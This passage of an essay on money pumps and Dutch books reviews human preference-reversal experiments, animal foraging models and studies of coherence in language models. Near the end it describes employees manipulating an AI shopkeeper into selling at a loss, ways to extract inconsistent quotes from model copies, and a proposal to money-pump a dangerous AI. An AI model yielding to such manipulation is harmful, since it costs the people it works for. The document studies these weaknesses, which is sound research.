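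A buyer who follows causal decision theory reasons that the purchase cannot change what is in the boxes, and that at least one of them must contain money. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so the buyer expects to gain at least 50 cents by taking it. Once the buyer has paid, the choice becomes evidence about the prediction, and the box seems to be worth only 75 cents.

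If the buyer always takes a box, the seller only has to predict which one more accurately than a random guess, which is right half the time. The seller doesn't need 75% accuracy, as long as the prize is adjusted so that the buyer still sees a bargain.

| Accuracy of prediction | Prize in a filled box | Least the buyer expects to gain | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
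| 60% | $2.20 | $0.10 | $0.12 |
| 75% | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 100% | $3.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the 75% version into a sure loss. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that they will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday they expect, as an outsider would, to lose an average of 25 cents on it. So they pay the 20 cents, although they could have kept their money by refusing both offers. As in the Upfront Money Pump, the buyer pays to avoid their own later choice. A seller who only wanted to maximize average profit wouldn't offer to cancel, because Tuesday's sale earns five cents more on average.

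The buyer's preferences and credences can be coherent on each day. The loss comes from the buyer's theory of how to apply them when someone has predicted the choice, which the four axioms don't settle. Coherence therefore doesn't protect an embedded agent from every sure loss. A less definite state of belief might help. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could keep several sets of credences, including one on which each box is probably empty, and judge each option by whichever set makes it look worst. This buyer would refuse both boxes.

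### Whether the predictor has to exist

Philosophers have long used Newcomb's problem to argue about causal decision theory. In it, a being gives a million dollars to people it predicted would turn down a smaller sum. One can reply that such beings don't exist, so the theory costs its followers nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this reply is weaker against their seller, who profits from the sale and so has a reason to set it up.

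The prediction is also plausible. Many people follow patterns when they play rock-paper-scissors, and Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that, after about 2.2 million rounds, had won 61% more rounds than it had lost. AI systems may be much easier to predict. If a buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has a copy, the seller can run the copy on the same offer beforehand to see what the buyer will choose.

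A buyer who can toss a coin in private has a good defence. If the seller still leaves $3 in one of the boxes, the buyer will find it half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory never requires the coin toss, because it treats a random choice as no better than the best box. The seller might also detect that the buyer is using a coin and empty both boxes in response. Tossing the coin would then lose money, so the causal decision theorist would go back to choosing a box directly.

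If causal decision theory is supposed to give correct advice in every possible situation, a merely possible seller is enough for a counterexample. A defender can only reply that the theory was never meant for such cases or that losing the money is rational. But whether AI systems will stop using the theory depends on how often they will meet such a seller, as in the earlier cost-benefit inequality.

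Learning could also solve the problem without a change of theory. An agent that satisfied Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion and met this seller repeatedly would find that buying pays less than refusing, and would almost always refuse. But it would have to meet an actual seller, and lose some money, to learn this.

### When the offer is evidence

Dutch-book arguments usually assume that a bet measures a credence without disturbing it. Lina Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz challenged this in *The Interference Problem for the Betting Interpretation of Degrees of Belief* (2013). They argued that an agent should consider how likely the claim would be if the agent took the bet, given that someone has offered it. This can differ from the agent's ordinary credence, because the offer may be evidence about the claim, and placing the bet may affect whether the claim is true.

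An agent alone in a locked room might have credence 0.99 that nobody will speak to it in the next hour. No bookie can test this by offering a bet, because the offer would make the claim false. Someone who bets a large sum on sleeping well tonight may stay awake worrying about the money. In both cases, the agent can consistently refuse to bet at the credence it had before the offer.

The digit of pi gives a less extreme case. Suppose a stranger offers the agent a $1 bet on 7 for nine cents. At a credence of 0.1, this looks like a bargain. But suppose half of all such sellers have calculated the digit and offer the bet only when it will lose, while the other half always offer it. If the digit is 7, the agent receives an offer half the time, and if it isn't, the agent always does. After the offer, the credence should therefore be

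(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.053.

The bet is worth just over five cents, so the agent should refuse to pay nine. It still can't calculate the digit, but it can protect itself from people who may have calculated it by asking why they want to trade. How well this works depends on how accurately the agent estimates who is making the offer.

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from an offer. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest has read its source code. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends the system a certain message only if either there is a scandal or the system will pay the researcher $100 million on reading the message, but not both.

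The system follows evidential decision theory, which treats its own choices as evidence about the world. When the message arrives, it reasons that there is no scandal if it pays and there is one if it refuses. Paying looks $50 million cheaper, so it pays, even though the payment doesn't prevent any scandal.

| | System that would pay | System that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No scandal (99.6%) | Gets the message and pays $100 million | Gets no message and loses nothing |
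| Scandal (0.4%) | Gets no message and loses $150 million | Gets the message and loses $150 million |
| Average loss | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

An evidential decision theorist would refuse the seller's boxes, and a causal decision theorist would ignore the message because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. So each is safe from the other's exploiter in these cases.

### When the menu depends on the agent

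Philosophers diagram a money pump by listing every offer and what each answer leads to, and they treat the list as fixed before the agent chooses. In the blackmail case, however, how the system chooses determines whether it gets the message. A system that would pay gets one 99.6% of the time, while a system that would refuse almost never does. How an embedded agent would respond to an exploiter can therefore affect whether one approaches it.

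The outcomes on the list can also depend on the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure ½ and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure ½, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew in advance which option it would pick, the other would look better. An agent that knew everything about its own program and always took the better option would therefore contradict itself. Their bounded agent learns that the second option pays nothing whenever it takes it, and settles on the ½.

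Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss the general difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2019). A video game player is outside the game and can treat each button as leading to a definite result, but a robot in the real world is part of what it is trying to predict. Suppose the robot is choosing between $5 and $10 and can reason about its own program. If it could prove that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" would be true in formal logic, simply because the robot won't take the $10. The robot might use that statement as its reason for taking the $5.

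A money pump depends on statements of the same kind. Mr S. pays at the first upfront offer because of what would happen if he refused. If he knew his own program well enough to prove that he will pay, he would need a way to reason about a refusal that can't occur. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a fixed diagram can't by itself show that an embedded agent has passed up something better, because it assumes what the agent would have got by choosing differently.

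## What exploitation does to people, and what happens without it

People also have limited computing power and live in the world they reason about. Experimenters can run a money pump on them and see whether they keep paying. Few have tried, and those who did mostly exploited preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down.

### When choices and prices disagree

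Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced preference reversals with pairs of bets that had about the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Those bets were imaginary, but 11 of 14 students who played for real money also made such reversals.

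Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that someone pricing a bet starts from the prize and doesn't lower that figure enough to allow for the chance of losing. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the probabilities.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig show how a trader could exploit a woman who prefers a safe lottery ticket to a long shot but prices the safe ticket at $3 and the long shot at $5. She starts with $2.

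| Step | Ticket she holds | Her money |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | $2 |
| She buys the long shot for $5 | Long shot | −$3 |
| She swaps it for the safe ticket | Safe ticket | −$3 |
| She sells the safe ticket for $3 | None | $0 |

The trader now has both tickets back, and her $2.

This works even if her preferences aren't cyclic. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes a 1990 study by Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, which examined 620 reversals where a sum of money set by the researchers lay between the person's two prices. People also chose between that sum and each bet. Only 10% of the response patterns formed a cycle. In about two-thirds of cases, the person had overpriced the long shot: they said it was worth more than the sum, but chose the sum over the bet. Experiments on preference reversals therefore provide evidence mostly about inconsistent prices, and less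 about people like Mr S.

### How rarely researchers have looked

In 2016, Arkes and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles that mentioned transitivity together with money pumps or Dutch books, but none documented a person repeatedly losing money because of intransitive choices among three or more options. They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the principle that reversals violate. Only four tested whether people reversed their preferences and lost money as a result.

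The reviewers also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one new study deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets as though two things could be more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all.

All three reviewers are critics of coherence as a general standard of rationality, and would rather judge a way of deciding by how well it works in its environment. But they warn that the lack of evidence for costs in their searches is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have looked for them, found nothing and been unable to publish. Most of the 107 articles don't describe an attempted money pump, so they can't be counted as failed attempts, and people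 who successfully swindle others have no reason to write an article about it.

### When experimenters ran the pump

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien published the earliest of the four experiments in 1985. Participants chose between the two bets in each of six pairs and priced every bet, then repeated both tasks. The experimenters told one group that they might make any trades consistent with its answers, but didn't mention a money pump. After the first run, they took this group through one round of trades for every reversal, using real money. Braga reports the results.

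| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, with the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Reversals per person, without it | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Average gap between the two prices, with the pump | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Average gap between the two prices, without it | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Arkes and colleagues report that the pump cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals less frequent. They seem to compare the two groups across both runs, which gives average gaps of about $2.52 and $4.10. Braga compares the first run with the second, between which reversals fell by about a third in the group that had lost money and by about a tenth in the other. Braga's comparison is the better test of what losing money does, because nobody had lost any to the pump during the first run. However, the group that lost money started with more reversals, so it had more room to improve.

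Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a harsher version in 1990. They repeated the same pair of bets and the same losing trades until the person's prices matched their choice. With a limit of two rounds of trades, reversals fell from 39 to 5. Without a limit, they fell from 55 to 1 after three rounds.

In Braga's account, 83 people faced three pairs of bets. On the first pair, 29 made a reversal, and they took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. By the third pair, 40 people had lost money at some point, and only one of them made another reversal. Of the 43 who had never lost any, six made a reversal, so some people who had avoided exploitation until then were still vulnerable to it.

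The other two experiments found much the same. In the 2003 study by Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren, participants initially made reversals in 33% of cases. The rate halved after three rounds of trades and was below 5% after the ninth. Cherry and Shogren reported in 2007 that only two of their 54 participants were still making reversals after three rounds.

Most of these people stopped paying within a few rounds, and none became a steady source of income. It is less clear that they changed their minds about the bets. Braga points out that Chu and Chu's participants had no chance of playing the bets, so their opinion of the bets didn't matter. They could avoid further losses by naming any two prices that matched their choice.

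### Whether the lesson needs a real loss

People carried the lesson over to new tasks, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) summarise in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Chu and Chu's participants avoided reversals with new pairs of bets. In the 2003 experiment, people who had lost money to the pump also became more consistent about hypothetical lotteries in which the prize was an experience, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did this mainly by lowering their prices for long shots.

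Cherry and Shogren then found that explaining money pumps to some participants with made-up examples had similar effects, so people didn't have to lose anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic had seen a hint of this in 1971, when they interviewed the 11 students who had made reversals for real money and urged them to reconsider. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the interviewer explained how a money pump could keep taking their points. The other two changed nothing and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

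For those three students, a merely possible exploiter was enough. But someone had to find the inconsistency and describe the exploiter to them, which never happens to most people with inconsistent prices. The students were also under some pressure to agree.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that people often meet obvious money pumps outside the laboratory, except in confidence tricks. They think people mostly protect themselves from such tricks with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, which is the same defence the stubborn Mr S. uses.

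### Repeated markets without a pump

Even if exploiters are rare, ordinary trading might teach people to be consistent. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested this with auctions in which no experimenter exploited anyone's inconsistency. Five people at a time named the lowest price at which they would sell a bet. The lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price, the other four played it, and the auction ran five times. Among those with money at stake, Braga's figures imply that reversals fell from 29 out of 60 to 18. Errors in the usual direction were no longer more common than errors in the opposite one.

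Braga, and Loomes and colleagues, both suspect that the participants were partly following the market price. The price in this kind of auction is low because it is the second-lowest anyone asked. People who see it may lower their own asking price next time, and they can lower it further for a long shot because its value is harder to judge.

Loomes and colleagues therefore used the middle price in an experiment with 175 students. The safe bet offered an 81% chance of £4 and the long shot a 19% chance of £18. Each auction ran six times.

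| Choices compared with selling prices | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| All reversals | 59 | 61 |

When the students were buying, the total rose from 49 to 53. Experience did narrow another inconsistency, the gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would sell it for.

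People learn slowly from markets partly because most errors there lose them no money, as with the machine selling bets at random prices. A woman who bids £4 for a bet that is worth £3 to her loses money only if the market price is between £3 and £4.

Later work hasn't settled how durable preference reversals are. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that people's choices between bets agreed better with the prices they put on them when they had a financial reason to answer truthfully. With such incentives, stable preferences plus random error could explain the data. But Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe reversals as easy to replicate and hard to eliminate without considerable effort. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together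 explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people stated the value of a bet as a probability of winning instead of an amount of money. Changing the question this way doesn't make people lose money or teach them anything, so fewer reversals need not mean that anyone has become more rational.

A handful of small experiments suggest that an actual exploiter corrects inconsistent prices faster and more reliably than an ordinary market does. In these experiments, though, the loss followed within minutes and its cause was easy to see.

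### Competition between exploiters

If only one trader knows the ticket buyer's prices, that trader can take $2 from her. If several traders know them, each can attract her business by charging less for the long shot or paying more for the safe ticket. They will keep offering her better prices until a trip round the cycle earns them almost nothing. Her preferences are as inconsistent as before, but she now trades at market prices instead of her own. In 2007 the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv made a general case that competition protects people in this way, and called it an impossibility theorem for Dutch books.

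Gustafsson's remark that victims would still lose their money is therefore true if exploiters take turns, but not if they compete on price. Competition doesn't help someone who can't compare offers or who deals with a single seller. Mr S. can't get a better deal elsewhere if one department head controls all three posts. The prospect of profit also gives traders a reason to look for inconsistent customers.

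Traders can profit from incoherent prices without knowing anything about anyone's preferences. In a prediction market, people buy and sell "yes" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If "yes" shares on a question cost 47 cents and "no" shares cost 50, traders can make a sure profit by buying both. Their purchases push the two prices up until they add up to about a dollar.

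But the people on the other side of these trades may each be coherent and just disagree, like the couple with different credences in rain. So this kind of trading can make a market's prices coherent without making anyone in it more coherent. Loomes and colleagues make a similar point about consumers, who notice professional traders only through their effect on prices.

### Economists with inconsistent beliefs

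Inconsistent beliefs might do harm without any trading, if they also tend to be wrong. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for this among 133 people at a meeting of the American Economic Association, nearly all of them economists. They asked about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. If C means having the cancer and + means testing positive, the laws of probability require that

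P(C | +) / P(+ | C) = P(C) / P(+).

The researchers supplied the probability of having the cancer and the probability of testing positive, and asked for the probability of each given the other. Suppose 3% of men have the cancer and 6% test positive. Someone who thinks the test detects 80% of cancers must then think that 40% of men who test positive have cancer. Answers of 20% and 10% would be just as consistent, and might be badly wrong.

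The consistent economists were "if anything, less accurate" than the others about the risk of prostate cancer. An earlier draft, *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?* (2010), made the stronger claim that economists with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average. Inconsistency also did not predict whether a man had taken the test, and the advice of doctors and relatives mattered more.

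This is one survey, and it compared consistency on one pair of questions with accuracy on others. But it shows that, as with the bets on rain at random prices, we can't assume coherent beliefs are more accurate. An economist would have improved their decision about the test more by looking up the risks than by making their answers consistent.

People who choose incoherently may sometimes even earn more. Arkes and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson of more than 800 people. Those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk. However, expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to maximise money.

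### Animals that choose in a cycle

In 2007, Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer described a mathematical model in which the choices that best keep an animal alive form a cycle. Evolution would therefore not necessarily remove cyclic choices, even though an animal that wastes energy is more likely to die. The model animal uses one unit of energy in each period, starves if it reaches zero and can store at most 40 units. It feeds in one of three patches, where finding food provides two units.

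| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal does best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C.

C is better than B because it has more food and the same risk. The other two choices depend on the animal facing the same pair of patches again in later periods. If it has A and C, it can stay in A, where there are no predators, and move to C only when its reserves run low, because C will refill them quickly. If it has A and B, it should move to B earlier, while its reserves are still high. Ignoring predators, an animal with 15 units that stays in B has about a 1 in 20 chance of starving before it reaches 40, compared with about 1 in 14 million in C.

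Arkes and colleagues conclude that an animal that insisted on transitive choices would be worse off. That is true if we treat the three patches as the outcomes. But being in A with C to fall back on is a different prospect from being in A with only B to fall back on, much as in Broome's mountaineering example. The animal always picks the option that gives it the best chance of survival, so its choices fit a single utility function over whole lives.

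An exploiter could still cause trouble by changing which two patches were open. An animal that treated each new pair as permanent might go from A to B, from B to C and back to A, using energy on each move. Natural selection would work against this habit only if the available patches often changed in that way.

Natural selection can also favour transitive reasoning when there is no exploiter. Arkes and colleagues describe experiments with a fish, *Astatotilapia burtoni*, whose males fight over territory. A male that has watched other males fight in pairs can work out which of two rivals is stronger, even if he has never seen them fight each other. This helps him avoid attacking a stronger fish, which could injure him without knowing anything about how he reasons.

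## Coherence and exploitation in current AI systems

Most of the evidence about coherence in today's AI comes from language models. Researchers can ask a model to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes without offering it any trades. Developers train these models to predict text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. This training doesn't normally include an exploiter, so if more capable models choose more coherently, losses to an exploiter are unlikely to be the reason.

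### Choosing among 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They showed each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They used scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, as a rough measure of capability.

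| Property | What they measured | In more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How decisively the model favoured one outcome | More decisive |
| Transitivity | Chance that three outcomes formed a cycle | Fell below 1% in the largest |
| Fit to one utility function | Share of further choices that the fitted utilities predicted | Rose |
| Expected utility | Gap between a gamble's utility and the average utility of its outcomes | Shrank |

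Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a rate below 1% is low. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also gave similar rankings when the researchers changed the language, wording or labels, or put the question after a long programming task.

Forced choices are a poor test of completeness, though. An agent with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange still has to answer "A" or "B", and if it always gives the same answer, it appears to have a firm preference. A gap would be easier to detect if the model could decline to rank the options, or if researchers checked whether its choices stayed evenly split after they added a penny to one option.

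Some of the apparent gain in completeness may also come from models becoming less likely to pick whichever option comes first. A model that always does this appears to have no preferences if researchers average over both orders. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of what models would pay for, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, Llama 3.3 70B did so less often, and GPT-4o hardly ever did.

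The low cycle rate also depends partly on the list, which includes outcomes as different as receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Few systems would rank those inconsistently. Cycles are more common when the options are similar. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when the models judged long answers to the same question.

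### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and it chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

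This doesn't contradict the low cycle rate, because the rule is stricter than a ban on cycles. A model that chose A over C only 60% of the time would break the rule without having cyclic preferences.

Chawla and colleagues could often predict a model's choices better by assuming that it switches between several consistent rankings, much as a board's votes can form a cycle even when each director's ranking is consistent. On moral dilemmas, they needed about five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B, though they needed about three for Gemma on jokes. So a model can be coherent about one subject and not about another.

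Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

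Work the models did for outcomes they ranked high beat work they did for outcomes they ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models were able to do better work, since urging them to try hard produced a win rate of 76.8%. This weakens the case that such models would repair their own incoherence, because if an outcome's rank doesn't affect how hard a model works for it, the prospect of losing that outcome may not motivate a repair either.

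### A different meaning of "incoherence"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned, but they were measuring something else. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.02, while a larger one has 0.01 of each. The larger model's error is a quarter as big, but its error-incoherence is 50% instead of 25%.

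Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of very capable AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

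None of this measures whether a model satisfies the axioms. An agent that always reports credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is perfectly consistent from run to run, yet a bookie can exploit it. Another model might report 0.7 and 0.3 on one run and 0.3 and 0.7 on the next. Each pair is coherent, but if both runs bet the same owner's money, a bookie can profit from the difference, as with the married couple who disagree about the weather.

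### Scoring forecasts by an imaginary trader's profit

Several researchers have measured how incoherent a model's forecasts are by calculating what an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from prices that don't fit together, could earn from them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models separately about logically related events. They treated the answers as the opening prices of an automated market, which adjusts its prices as the trader buys. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

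−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 give a profit of about 4 cents, whereas a bookie who trades at fixed prices makes 20 cents. For small errors, the first kind of profit shrinks with the square of the error, and so does the average loss at random prices.

Paleka and colleagues counted a violation when the profit was at least one cent, which is roughly what credences of 0.5 in an event and 0.6 in its negation would give. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites and 52% on questions based on news articles. It did better when one event implied another, giving the implied event too low a probability in 27% of cases on the forecasting-website questions and 18% on the news questions.

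Newer models also make such errors. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 related questions in separate sessions. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 loses 10 cents by the same measure.

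With all models at their default reasoning settings, GPT-OSS-120B, a model from August 2025, did better on this test than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily more coherent on a particular task. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the well-known mistake of rating two things happening together as more likely than one of them. But it made a less familiar one in 29.2% of comparisons, where its probabilities moved the wrong way as some factor in the question became stronger.

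### Whether consistent forecasters are better forecasters

Models with more consistent beliefs also tended to have more accurate ones, unlike the economists who answered questions about prostate cancer. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. The correlation between the Brier score and the arbitrage score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions from the news, across forecasters built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and similar models. Some consistency checks were much more informative about accuracy than others.

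| Check | Correlation with error, forecasting websites | Correlation with error, news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities fit together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer match between the two rankings of their 15 models, with a correlation of 0.91. However, the models differed little in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, while the arbitrageur's profit varied by a factor of about a hundred.

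More capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't mean that making a model more consistent will improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini by generating related questions, working out how an arbitrageur would trade on the answers, and replacing the original forecasts with the arbitrageur's corrected prices. The forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other consistency checks. A model could pass the negation check without forecasting well by answering 50% to every question.

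### How people took advantage of an AI shopkeeper

No one can trade on the forecasts in these tests, so the arbitrageur's profits are only measurements. Project Vend, by contrast, involved real customers and money. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a modified version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of Claudius's instructions, which told it to make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers.

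According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), mischievous employees goaded Claudius, an AI shopkeeper, into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Customers can take money from a shop like this in several ways, and each calls for a different defence.

| Source of the loss | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | A customer invents a promise of a discount | Check the records |
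| Persuasion | A customer pleads until the price falls | Refuse to sell below cost |
| Poor pricing | The shop sets a price without checking its costs | Look up the costs |
| Preference cycle | A customer charges the shop for swaps that return it to where it started | Remove the cycle or refuse the swaps |

The tungsten sales combined persuasion with poor pricing. They weren't a money pump, because the shop didn't end up with the cubes it had started with. For that, the employees would have had to sell the cubes back to Claudius for more than they had paid. Coherent preferences wouldn't have prevented the loss, because a shopkeeper that consistently cared more about pleasing customers than about profit would also have sold the cubes cheaply. This fits Bales's point that exploitation usually works by means other than money pumps.

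Anthropic thought that changing Claudius's set-up or using more capable models could fix most of its failures. The Decoder reports that in the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and better tools made the business profitable as it expanded to New York and London. But customers could still manipulate Claudius, and it still made legal errors. Because the models, tools and locations changed together, the experiment can't show how much anyone learned from the earlier losses. It does show that a shop can become profitable while customers can still exploit it.

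Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market with AI agents on both sides. Customers' agents search for businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and pay for what they buy. Researchers can measure how much participants gain and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. An agent that believes an exaggerated claim can lose money in a single purchase, but to look for money pumps, researchers would also have to let agents resell or exchange what they had bought.

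Models have the kind of inconsistent prices that a money pump requires. If an agent values one flight at $300 and another at $250, it should consider $50 a fair payment for exchanging them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a person would pay for flights, flats and hotels, and found large and persistent violations of this rule. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes work from 2025 in which Alina Chadwick and colleagues built money pumps and Dutch books that exploited language models directly. Pumps are therefore possible against current models, but researchers looking for a flaw built these, and Claudius's customers had easier ways to get a bargain.

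### Copies, memory and repeated testing

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that separate conversations make language models especially easy to exploit. Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These probabilities are consistent if A and B are incompatible. But if the model always gives its most likely answer, it will give the contradictory answers "no", "no" and "yes". Goldstein extends this reasoning to probabilities and choices, and concludes that all such models are open to Dutch books and money pumps.

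The argument assumes, among other things, that an ideal model would be uncertain which statements about likelihoods and preferences should come next. But training might make a model confident about which number to give, so "never" may be too strong. Goldstein also allows that a model might avoid the problem within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers.

Andrews and Sarkar's results support that distinction. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. A model that meets each offer in a new conversation is like Mr S. when he judges each swap as if it were the last. It can't follow Thornley's policy of remembering what it has refused, or learn from its losses as most people in the money-pump experiments did within a few rounds. Saved notes like Claudius's can help, but only if the agent records the right things and consults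 them.

An exploiter may be able to make a model less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to some of their questions, such as a remark that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%". Such irrelevant details could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold.

A flaw is more valuable to an exploiter when the model has many copies. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, so a trader who found an inconsistency in one copy could expect to find it in others. Variable answers don't necessarily protect a model either. Suppose a model prices a ticket at $4 half the time and $6 half the time, and a trader can ask for a price in ten new conversations before buying anything. The chance of getting both prices is 511 in 512. If the model honours its quotes, the trader can buy at $4 and sell at $6. A human seller would probably become suspicious well before the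 tenth request.

Language models are also easy to test at scale. Andrews points out that the huge number of possible comparisons limits experiments on people but may be an advantage with models, because researchers can generate questions and collect answers in large numbers. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers. But developers can run the same tests before a trader does, and then correct every copy of the model at once. A business can also limit how many quotes each customer gets. These studies didn't run the same money pump on people and models, so the claim that models are easier to exploit remains an inference.

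Goldstein suggests using this weakness for safety, by money-pumping a dangerous AI system until it runs out of resources. That would work only while the system kept accepting the trades, and giving it a shared memory could be enough to make it stop accepting them.

### What training seems to do

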